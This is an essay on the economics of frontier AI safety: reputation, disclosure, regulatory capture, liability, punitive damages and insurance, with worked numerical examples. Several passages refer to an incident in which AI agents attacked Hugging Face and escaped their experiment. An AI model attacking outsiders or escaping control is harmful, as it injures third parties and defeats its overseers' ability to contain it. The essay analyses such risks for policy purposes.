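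A developer may also gain much more from cheating than the price of the tests, because tests take time. Amodei thought that Anthropic had lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back. If releasing a model early is worth $20 billion to a developer, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating again rises to 4%, even if the whole franchise is at stake. A developer might also think that whoever builds the next generation of models will dominate the market for good, and then it would care much less about what today's customers think of it in five years.

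The most serious problem with relying on reputation is that customers and investors may not learn of a developer's carelessness in time. Leaks and near misses can reveal it before anyone gets hurt, and reputation works well when they do. But for some dangers, the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself, when it may be too late to switch to a more careful developer.

Suppose a developer could save $1 billion a year by dropping a precaution, but doing so would raise the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice the change unless the disaster happened, so q is only 0.1%. Dropping the precaution then costs the developer an expected $0.5 billion of its $500 billion franchise, which leaves it $0.5 billion ahead. The expected harm is $5 billion, five times what the developer saves. The developer would make this choice even though it could lose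 everything, because exposure is so unlikely.

### Disclosure without compulsion

Customers can learn how safe a model is before a leak or an accident if its developer chooses to show them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that competition can make sellers disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it.

Suppose five developers offer models that would be worth $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million a year to a hospital chain, depending on how safe they are. Each developer can prove its model's value with test results. If none of them publishes its results, the chain can't tell the models apart and will pay $6 million, the average, for any of them.

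The safest developer can do better by publishing its results and charging $10 million. The four remaining models are worth $5 million on average, so the developer with the $8 million model publishes too. That lowers the average to $4 million, and the developer with the $6 million model follows. The last two models average $3 million, so the developer with the $4 million model also publishes. Only the least safe developer has not published, so everyone knows its model is worth $2 million.

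Economists call this unravelling. It needs no regulator, but it does need a way to stop developers from lying, such as ordinary fraud law or a trusted auditor. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang backed auditors, and Zuckerberg called for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators", according to Mathur.

In practice, unravelling often stops partway. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings sold in the United States before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, the low-fat dressings all had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

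Ronald Dye suggested one reason for such failures in 1985. If buyers can't tell whether a seller is hiding bad news or has no news, they can't treat silence as proof of the worst. Dye was writing about company managers and investors, but his argument applies to any seller that might have nothing to disclose.

Suppose the hospitals are now looking at ten developers. Five have no test results, perhaps because nobody has devised a good test for their models. Those models are worth $6 million on average. The other five have results showing that their models are worth $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million, as before. The hospitals don't know which developers have results.

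The developers with the three best results publish them. The other two with results do not, so hospitals cannot tell them from the five that have nothing to publish. These seven developers' models are worth $36 million in total, so hospitals will pay the average, about $5.1 million, for each. The developer that knows its model is worth only $2 million therefore gets about $3.1 million more than the model is worth. It has no reason to publish, and neither does the one with the $4 million model.

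Dye's problem is probably worse for AI than for salad dressing. A manufacturer can easily measure fat, so customers could reasonably be suspicious if it didn't publish the figure. AI developers don't know about many of their models' dangers, so a developer that hides bad results can believably claim it has none to publish. It can also run 20 tests and publish only the five best results, and customers won't know about the other 15.

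Large customers can solve this problem without a government. A hospital chain could refuse to buy any model unless an independent evaluator had run a particular test and sent it the results. Developers could then no longer claim to have nothing to report. Smaller customers would find it harder to demand a test, but they would benefit if the results became public. A law that made every developer run the same test and publish the result would also solve the problem, while leaving decisions about safety spending to developers and their customers. So even someone who trusts customers to reward safety could support compulsory testing and disclosure.

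### What customers want

Suppose now that disclosure works perfectly and developers keep every promise. Customers would still pay mainly for protection from harm to themselves.

Customer pressure can also protect outsiders, because the two groups often want the same things. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that competition to build better coding assistants may produce more controllable AI as a by-product, even if none of the companies is thinking about safety. A programmer doesn't want an assistant that deletes files it was told to leave alone. Research that makes the assistant follow such instructions may also make it less likely to break into a stranger's computer.

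Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that regulators should say which market failure they want to correct and why market incentives make it worse. They worry that a rule against large models, for example, could prevent developers from building the models that would be easiest to control. They point to growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align with users' intentions. But the attack on Hugging Face shows that greater capability has not automatically made models controllable.

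The by-product argument works only when customers want what is good for everyone else. Zuckerberg considers an agent aligned when it does what its user intends. A fraudster wants that too, and the more faithfully the agent obeys him, the worse for his victims. The developer earns no extra revenue from him by refusing to help, and it may annoy honest customers when its model wrongly refuses them too.

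Customers may still punish a developer for harming outsiders if they see the harm as a warning about their own risk. A bank that reads about the attack on Hugging Face might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI is careful with the bank's data. The reputational loss could then be large even though the victim wasn't a customer. But the size of the loss depends on how much customers can learn from the incident about the products they use, and they may learn little from an accident in an experiment with an unreleased model.

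Some customers will also pay to protect strangers, as people do when they buy fair-trade coffee. Each pays the full extra cost of the safer model, but everyone shares the benefit, so most will be tempted to let others pay. Altruistic customers would close more of the gap in safety spending than the self-interested ones in the previous section's worked example, but nobody knows how much more.

### What investors and customers have punished so far

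Investors have a direct interest in a developer's reputation because it affects the value of their shares. They may also care about harm to some outsiders. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies loses money if one company's AI damages the others, so it has a reason to want that company to take more care than its founder would. But the fund may have little influence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

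There is little direct evidence on whether businesses pay more for safer AI models, or whether investors value developers less after safety incidents. A new model usually differs from the old one in price, speed and ability as well as safety, so a rise in sales doesn't show what customers were paying for. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, make most of their money from advertising, so their share prices reveal little about how investors respond to AI safety incidents.

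The Muse delay is some evidence for Zuckerberg's view. He said that Meta delayed Muse because it was "clearly the right thing for people and for us", according to Mathur. If Meta voluntarily gave up several months of sales, it must have thought that an unsafe release would cost it more, or cared about something besides profit. But the account comes from Meta's own chief executive, and it doesn't show whether waiting a few more months would have been better.

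Meta's social media business is a less encouraging example. The Express Tribune reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of American states that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers. The settlement would also require a daily time limit for teenage users. If the claims were true, the advertisers who provide most of Meta's revenue had not made it protect young users, and these changes came only through a lawsuit.

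Another comparison, from Infobae, is CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software crashed its customers' computers in 2024 and disrupted thousands of flights. The victims were mostly customers, the cause was obvious and the news spread within hours, so conditions were ideal for the market to punish the mistake. CrowdStrike's share price fell by about a third in the following weeks, but it recovered within a year and the company kept most of its business.

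Older research on other industries suggests that how much a company loses when it causes harm depends heavily on whom it harms. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that when companies recalled faulty drugs and cars, their shareholders lost much more than the recall cost. Later researchers disputed the result for cars. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies that broke environmental laws, where the victims are mostly outsiders rather than customers, lost market value only about equal to their legal penalties. Investors seemed to expect these companies to pay their fines and lose hardly any business.

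## The case that government failure is worse

Someone can accept that customers and investors do little to protect outsiders and still oppose government oversight, because they expect government to do worse. Officials make mistakes, act slowly and sometimes end up serving the companies they oversee.

### Comparing two imperfect institutions

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government or some other non-profit body should pay for research. Harold Demsetz replied in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that nobody could reach this conclusion by studying markets alone. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches one of two contestants, then gives the prize to the other.

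Demsetz criticized the "nirvana approach" of judging a real market against an ideal that no institution could reach. He wanted economists to compare real markets with real governments. Government officials, for example, can be as afraid of risk as anyone in business, and politicians also worry about losing elections.

He also denied that moral hazard makes insurance markets inefficient. He argued that insurers leave some risks uninsured because covering them would cost too much, just as mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground, and that neither is wasteful. Greenwald and Stiglitz later weakened this argument by showing that a government with no better information could often reduce the losses from moral hazard. But they didn't compare markets with real governments, as they partly admitted in their footnote about politics.

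Demsetz's test applies equally to opponents of regulation. If they list the faults of a proposed agency and conclude that the market is better, they too have assessed only one of the alternatives. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) accuses Demsetz himself of doing this in an essay on property rights published two years before the test.

In the earlier example of a model that could cause a $1,000 billion disaster, safety spending and expected harm totaled $10.7 billion if customers couldn't see how careful the developer was, and $6.4 billion if they could. Suppose a regulator makes the developer spend $6 billion, half on useful precautions and half on pointless paperwork. The useful half reduces expected harm to $1 billion, so the total is $7 billion. Despite wasting $3 billion, this regulator does much better than a market with uninformed customers, though slightly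 worse than one with well-informed customers. If it also delays the model long enough to cost the public $4 billion in lost benefits, the total rises to $11 billion, and even the market with uninformed customers does better.

### How industries acquire regulation

The regulator in this example is clumsy but honest, but *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, gave a reason to expect worse. It argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article that Stigler never used the phrase there.

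His explanation was that a small group with a lot at stake will usually beat a large group whose members each have little at stake. At the time, American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but an oil company could gain millions by keeping the limits in place.

Stigler thought the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But cash would have attracted new refiners who wanted a share, so companies prefer rules that keep newcomers out. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the regulator of American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Federal control over insurance for new banks had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%.

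Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where the average railway journey was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, where it could compete with the trains, and 14,000 pounds if it served only one. That difference is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads. However, Stigler found higher limits in states with better roads, which is what a regulator who cared about the public would choose.

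Stigler claimed too much, and an essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among his article's five main weaknesses. Later events also weakened his case. Congress opened the airlines to new competitors in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most of the large companies in both industries objected. It then closed the Civil Aeronautics Board but kept the rules on aircraft safety. Stigler's best examples were about prices and market entry, so they are weaker evidence about safety rules.

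Safety rules can still protect large companies by accident. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes this milder version of the theory, which comes from Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist. Requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective may be good for patients, but large drug companies can afford it much more easily than small ones. Similarly, the American banking reforms of 2010 were supposed to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to close or sell up.

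### The accusation against AI developers

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI progress and an antitrust waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss slowing down (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied the next day in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, and that they should stop pretending antitrust law had to be suspended so that they could "form a cartel". If they didn't slow down, he said, people would know that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

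Other critics on the right explain how this would work. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that AI companies lose a lot of money racing each other, so agreeing to slow down would let them spend less without fear of falling behind.

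Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, also thinks the industry could end up controlling its overseers, but she wants more government as a result. She criticises a plan by Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, for a standard-setting body run as a public-private partnership, because she fears that AI companies would have too much influence over its funding and organisation. She wants an independent institution with enough public money and talent to monitor the market on its own. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, take a similar view of the antitrust waiver, calling the request "a ruse" but still proposing a way to hold safety talks.

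Sacks and Ramos worry about different kinds of capture. Sacks fears a regulator that serves a cartel by being too strict with newcomers, while Ramos fears one that is too lenient with the leading companies. The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous leniency can be. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification, and 346 people died in two crashes. Letting more companies into the market would address excessive strictness but not leniency.

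Companies may want common rules even when they aren't seeking a cartel. A developer that delays a model alone loses customers to its rivals, but it avoids that loss if every developer has to wait. The National makes this point about AI companies' calls for regulation, and a model of the AI race from the University of Chicago gives a similar reason.

This also answers part of Sacks's challenge. Anthropic can slow down alone, but then OpenAI may take its customers. The two companies could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. So if Sacks opposes both an antitrust waiver and a regulator, he leaves each company to slow down by itself and hope the other follows.

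None of this proves that Amodei's motives are pure. But neither sincerity nor a profit motive determines whether a rule is good, so it is more useful to ask whom the rule would keep out.

### Would safety rules keep competitors out?

If an audit cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but a start-up that earns $50 million could not afford it because it would take all of its revenue. But a company that wants to train a frontier model must already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power and staff. The audit would add perhaps a tenth to its costs, and the main barrier to entry would still be the cost of building the model.

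Audits would therefore damage competition most if the rules applied to companies well behind the frontier. Amodei says the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece. Hot Air also carries an allegation that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a draft law covering any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26, and today's leading models use about 10^27. If the computing for one of those leading models costs $1 billion, a company paying the same prices would reach California's threshold by spending $100 million and the alleged threshold by spending only $10 million, which many start-ups can raise.

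A revenue threshold protects small companies more directly. California's law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A new company can therefore build a large model and start selling it before those duties apply. But a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has no customers is also exempt from them, even if its model is dangerous.

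The American Conservative doubts that thresholds exempting small companies from a rule prevent cartels. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high, and he tried to limit them to companies with at least 50 employees. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, which let industries write their own codes of competition. Even with a threshold, large companies can use the rule to fix prices. So it matters whether an antitrust waiver covers only safety or also lets companies discuss prices and release dates.

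There is little good evidence on what frontier AI rules would cost. Townhall's article on audits gives no figure. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up under the EU's proposed rules for high-risk AI applications. That would be a serious expense for a firm of ten people but trivial for OpenAI. However, the estimate was for products such as software for screening job applicants, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model or slowing its release.

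### What the lobbying records reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO counts about $37 million since the start of 2024. The three companies' headline figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to only $5.8 million, because the companies use different accounting methods. Meta spent another $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

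These figures show that the companies care about regulation, but not which rules they want or whether they get them. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns against inferring favourable treatment from a declared expense. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, according to Infobae. You would expect them to discuss these subjects whether OpenAI were building a cartel or sincerely wanted to coordinate on safety.

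Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though POGO says that company positions vary. If he is even mostly right, AI is a poor fit for Stigler's claim that industries usually set out to acquire regulation, because most of the industry seems to be resisting it. That resistance could still be a form of influence over government, but it doesn't create a regulator that could keep out new competitors.

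AI companies' lobbying also fails sometimes. They failed to get Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. Federal legislation had largely stalled at the end of November 2026, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that this could change when Democrats took control of Congress in January. Until there is a federal AI regulator with real powers, the evidence for regulatory capture has to come mainly from other industries.

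### Making capture harder

Supporters of oversight reply that some regulators are much easier to capture than others. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that an institution's efficiency depends more on its features, such as whether others can contest its decisions, than on whether it is a regulator, a court or a private arrangement.

Funding is one such feature. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That contract gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. The government could instead collect a levy from every developer and choose the evaluators itself, so no developer could punish an evaluator by ending its contract.

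Rotating inspectors every two years would help too, because an inspector who spends ten years at one company makes friends there and may hope for a job. But rotated inspectors would have to keep learning unfamiliar systems. Publishing records of meetings and decisions would let journalists and rival companies check for favouritism, although the regulator would have to keep some security details secret.

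Expertise is harder to arrange. Hot Air exaggerates when it claims that nobody outside a frontier AI company knows enough to check one, since METR and other outside researchers already study frontier models. But many of the best-qualified people work for developers or hope to, and banning a regulator from hiring them would make it more independent but less competent. Ramos proposes that governments invest heavily in their own expertise. She notes that a Trump executive order asks companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and assessing them well in so little time would require many skilled officials.

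### The cost of delay and mistakes

An honest, expert regulator could still do harm by holding back useful models. Sacks compares proposals for pre-release approval to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where people queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026) quotes him as saying that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win if AI had to wait as long.

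Suppose a new model would bring the public $200 billion of benefits a year beyond what existing models provide. Waiting 90 days for a licence would cost the public about $49 billion. To justify that cost, the review would have to lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by about one percentage point. A three-year review would cost $600 billion and would have to lower the chance by 12 points. If the disaster could kill everyone, a much smaller reduction might be enough.

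So the length of the wait and what it prevents matter a lot. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, according to Hot Air's summary. During that time, a developer couldn't use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The public might still get to use the model, so they would lose less than if licensing delayed its release for the same time. Later models might arrive more slowly, though.

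Officials also have more reason to fear approving a harmful product than delaying a useful one. The families of people killed by an approved drug will want to know why it was approved, but nobody can name the people who died because a good drug was delayed. Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs in the United States fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962, though later researchers disputed how much of the fall was due to the rules. American regulators' slowness in approving thalidomide, however, spared thousands of children from severe birth defects. In AI, the people who lose from delay also have rich allies, because developers waiting to sell their models will complain loudly.

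Safety measures can leave people less protected. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyse what had happened, because the models' safeguards blocked requests about cybersecurity. It used GLM, a Chinese model with fewer restrictions, instead, according to The American Conservative. Anthropic chose those safeguards itself and could loosen them within days. If a law had required them, Hugging Face might have had to wait for the law to change.

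A poor standard can last for years. Hot Air calls the 10^25 threshold a "stale definition" that the EU chose three years earlier. Lawmakers could make their rules expire unless renewed, or let an agency update the technical details. But an agency that can easily update the details can also easily weaken them, which would give lobbyists more opportunities to influence the rules.

Strict rules in one country may also send customers or developers elsewhere. Hot Air objects that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories, while Chinese developers release models that are nearly as good and up to 30 times cheaper. Suppose American rules halve the risk from each use of an American model, but some users switch to foreign models that are three times as risky as American models were before the rules. If a tenth of use moves abroad, total risk still falls by 25%. If a fifth moves, total risk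 stays the same, and if more than that moves, it rises.

A government can reduce this effect by applying the same rules to every model sold in its country, as it does with imported medicines. That is difficult when a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, because anyone can download them and run the model without buying anything.

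## The case for liability, insurance and private overseers

For people who distrust regulators, liability is an alternative to leaving safety to customers and investors. The state could make developers pay for the harm they cause and let them work out how to avoid it. Even Jensen Huang, who wants no new AI laws, thinks AI companies should remain subject to liability law. Many supporters of liability also want private supervisors, such as insurers or licensed auditors, because they expect these supervisors to learn faster than a government agency.

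The standard comparison of the two approaches is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Liability makes a firm pay after an accident, while regulation sets rules it must follow beforehand. Shavell argued that the choice depends on whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the firm, and what each system costs to run.

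### Who knows more about the risk

Shavell formalized the argument in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each firm in the model knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for all of them, and the best one suits a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. A firm that must pay for its accidents will instead choose the care that suits its own case. Shavell gives the example of a man cutting down a tree near his neighbour's garage, where no official could know much about the danger from that particular tree.

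AI developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but less than in most industries because there are few frontier developers. An agency that oversees a dozen companies could study each one and require more of the dangerous ones, whereas an agency that oversees 10,000 farms needs a uniform rule.

Liability also has an advantage over a tax when nobody knows the risk. A tax on an unknown harm is difficult to set, but under liability the injurer pays only for harm that occurs, as Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. The developer then has a reason to investigate the danger at its own expense.

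But a developer facing liability decides how much care to take based on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Shavell extends his model to cases where officials know something that firms don't. If firms underestimate the danger, they take too little care even when they would have to pay for all of the harm. For instance, a government might know from secret intelligence how close a terrorist group is to making a biological weapon, and so how much damage a helpful chatbot could do. Developers may also be overconfident by temperament, which is one of the biases Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups.

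### Whether the developer could pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the full damages that a court might award. The part it can't pay doesn't deter it. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more on care (x). The harm is h, the firm's assets are y, and q is the chance that victims sue. The firm counts only the smaller of the harm and its assets. If victims are certain to sue (q = 1) and the firm can pay for all the harm, it takes the right amount of care.

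In the earlier example of a model that could cause a $1,000 billion disaster, the ideal was to spend $3 billion on safety and leave a risk of 0.1%. A developer that can lose at most $500 billion chooses its safety spending, s (in billions of dollars), to minimise s + 10e^(−s). It spends ln 10, or about $2.3 billion, and leaves a risk of 0.2%. Spending plus expected harm comes to $4.3 billion, compared with $4.0 billion in the ideal case. Liability therefore achieves about 95% of the possible improvement over a market with no liability and uninformed customers, even though the developer ignores half of the harm.

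The extra cost to society rises with the size of the disaster. If the harm is r times what the developer can lose, the extra cost in this example is r − 1 − ln r billion dollars, or $0.3 billion when r is 2. For a $5 trillion disaster, r is 10 and the extra cost is $6.7 billion. The developer ought to spend $4.6 billion to prevent that disaster, but it still spends $2.3 billion because it has no more to lose than before.

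Trout tested whether real developers are judgment-proof by asking whether they could survive a $20 billion award, which seemed to be the most for which any company can buy commercial insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought such an award might well bankrupt the start-ups, although OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. To his surprise, he concluded that inability to pay was not the main distortion in developers' decisions, and that competition, overconfidence and the public-good problem in safety research probably mattered at least as much.

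Trout's figures date from the middle of 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. If it is now worth the $800 billion that Dean Ball suggested, the $20 billion of damage in Trout's test would be 2.5% of its value, which strengthens Trout's conclusion for accidents of that size. But Ball imagined a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, 250 times as much. A developer able to pay for $20 billion of damage can still be judgment-proof against the disasters that people worry about most.

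A company's valuation also overstates what victims would collect. Much of a start-up's worth lies in its algorithms, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in its staff, who can leave. This reduces compensation more than deterrence, because the prospect of losing $500 billion deters the owners whether or not victims receive the money. But if customers would abandon the developer after a disaster anyway, a court would have less left to take, and the threat of a lawsuit would add less to the developer's caution.

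### Lawsuits and their cost

Hugging Face knows which company's agents attacked it, but many victims of AI wouldn't know whose system harmed them. If a terrorist asks three different models for help over a year, and one of them is a free download, it may be impossible to establish which answer mattered. Shavell makes the same point about lung cancer, which might come from a patient's workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Trout adds that developers are unlikely to be held liable for some harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because nobody could work out which one was responsible.

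In the running example, the developer loses $100 billion of its own in a disaster even if nobody sues, and courts could take another $400 billion. If the chance of that is only one in four, the developer expects a disaster to cost it $200 billion on average. It then spends $1.39 billion on safety, the same as it would with well-informed customers and no liability.

Courts can sometimes correct for this. If only a quarter of victims win compensation, awarding those who do four times the harm they suffered will restore the right incentive. That could work for fraud or fake intimate images, but not where a single award would already take everything the developer has.

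*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) objects instead that courts are slow and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation into what went wrong. The victim is compensated, but other developers don't learn how to prevent similar accidents.

Liability usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator must pay its staff every year. But with so few developers, the regulator needn't be large. An agency with 500 employees at $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year. If developers released one model like the one in the example each year, and it could do at most $1 trillion of harm, even a perfect regulator could save only $0.3 billion beyond what capped liability achieves, so the agency would barely be worth having. If the maximum harm were $5 trillion,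 it could save up to $6.7 billion. Lawsuits after a great disaster are also expensive. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, estimated in 2005 that victims had received only about 42 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos claims in the United States.

The table below shows what liability achieves under different assumptions about the $1,000 billion disaster. The last row describes an overconfident developer that thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size. If it spends nothing on safety, it expects to lose 0.2% of $500 billion, or $1 billion. It expects the first dollar of safety work to save it exactly a dollar and later dollars to save it less, so it spends nothing.

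| | Safety spending ($bn) | Chance of disaster | Spending plus expected harm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | 3.00 | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| It can lose at most $500bn | 2.30 | 0.2% | 4.3 |
| As above, with a one-in-four chance that courts make it pay | 1.39 | 0.5% | 6.4 |
| It can lose at most $500bn, and thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size | 0 | 2% | 20.0 |

A developer's limited wealth therefore weakens liability modestly, at least when the harm is only twice what the developer can lose. The developer's mistakes about the risk weaken liability much more.

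Shavell thought society could use liability and regulation together. In his numerical example, firms might do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard makes each of them spend about $86 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if firms have $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, but using both is better still. The regulator can then lower the standard to $70, which makes the firms that would otherwise spend least on care spend more, while the fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to spend more than the standard requires. If firms have only $60,000 and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, that fear doesn't lead any of them to spend more than $86, and liability adds nothing to regulation.

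The equivalent for AI would be a modest set of compulsory precautions. Developers would still be liable for any harm they caused, even if they had taken those precautions. If compliance excused them from paying damages, they would have no reason to do more than the rules required.

### Punitive damages for disasters nobody could pay for

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts can deter harm too large for any developer to pay for or insure by collecting damages before it happens. When a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, it should pay for the damage it did, plus punitive damages for the larger risk it took. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would drop that requirement.

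Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The developer can pay only $500 billion, so the other $4.5 trillion of harm doesn't deter it. At those odds, the developer ignores $4.5 billion of expected harm. The same carelessness also creates a 2% chance of a smaller accident that does $1 billion of damage. To make the developer take account of the missing $4.5 billion, a court would have to award $225 billion in punitive damages each time the smaller accident happened, which the developer could pay.

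The calculation shows why the idea is attractive, but a court might refuse to apply it because the punitive award is 225 times the damage. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. A legislature could allow larger awards by statute, but the developer would challenge the statute in court.

The court would also need to know that the chance of the larger disaster was one in a thousand. If it was one in ten thousand, the right award would be $22.5 billion. Ordinary liability spares the state from estimating risks in advance, and Weil's version gives up much of this advantage. A judge would have to estimate a risk on which AI researchers disagree enormously, with one party spending hundreds of millions of dollars to make it look small.

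Even so, the judge would know more than a regulator who had to set a tax before anything went wrong, because an accident provides evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, investigators could study how the agents escaped and what else they might have done.

### Insurers as supervisors

Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers want to avoid paying claims, so they have reason to limit it. They can charge careful customers less, make customers bear the first part of any loss, inspect them, and refuse to pay if they break the policy's conditions. Trout adds that insurers sometimes pay for safety research and lobby for stricter regulation of the people they insure. Insurance improves safety overall only if these measures outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

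Trout reports that insurers have enforced private safety codes and spread good practice in some industries, but that in others they have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information that could help someone sue them.

For the largest AI disasters, an insurer would increase safety spending more by correcting a developer's estimate of the risk than by providing more cover. If a developer with $500 billion to lose bought another $20 billion of cover, at a premium that depended on how careful it was, it would act as though $520 billion were at stake. That would raise its safety spending by only about $40 million. If the insurer convinced the overconfident developer in the table that the risk was ten times what it thought, spending would rise from nothing to $2.3 billion. This fits Trout's conclusion that insurers could do the most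 good by correcting problems other than judgment-proofness.

However, this approach requires the insurer to judge the risk better than the developer does. The insurer has less access to the model and no record of past AI disasters. Its advantage is that it isn't trying to launch a product and loses money if it underestimates the risk, although the underwriter who made the mistake may have changed jobs before the claims arrive.

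Insurers currently supervise very little of the catastrophic risk because they don't cover it. Trout says brokers expect existing policies to pay for most ordinary losses so far, such as those from chatbots' false statements and copyright infringement. But almost all policies exclude damage from war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for any one error.

Some insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks, which removes their reason to inspect the AI systems involved. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared new exclusions for generative AI in 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies.

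A law could force developers to buy insurance, but insurers can pay only so much. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they owe, at about $1.1 trillion, which would cover less than a quarter of the losses from a $5 trillion disaster. He therefore proposes requiring only a few major developers to insure, only against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and only up to what insurers can bear. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, so that developers couldn't shop around for the least demanding one. He would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that owns its insurer is insuring itself.

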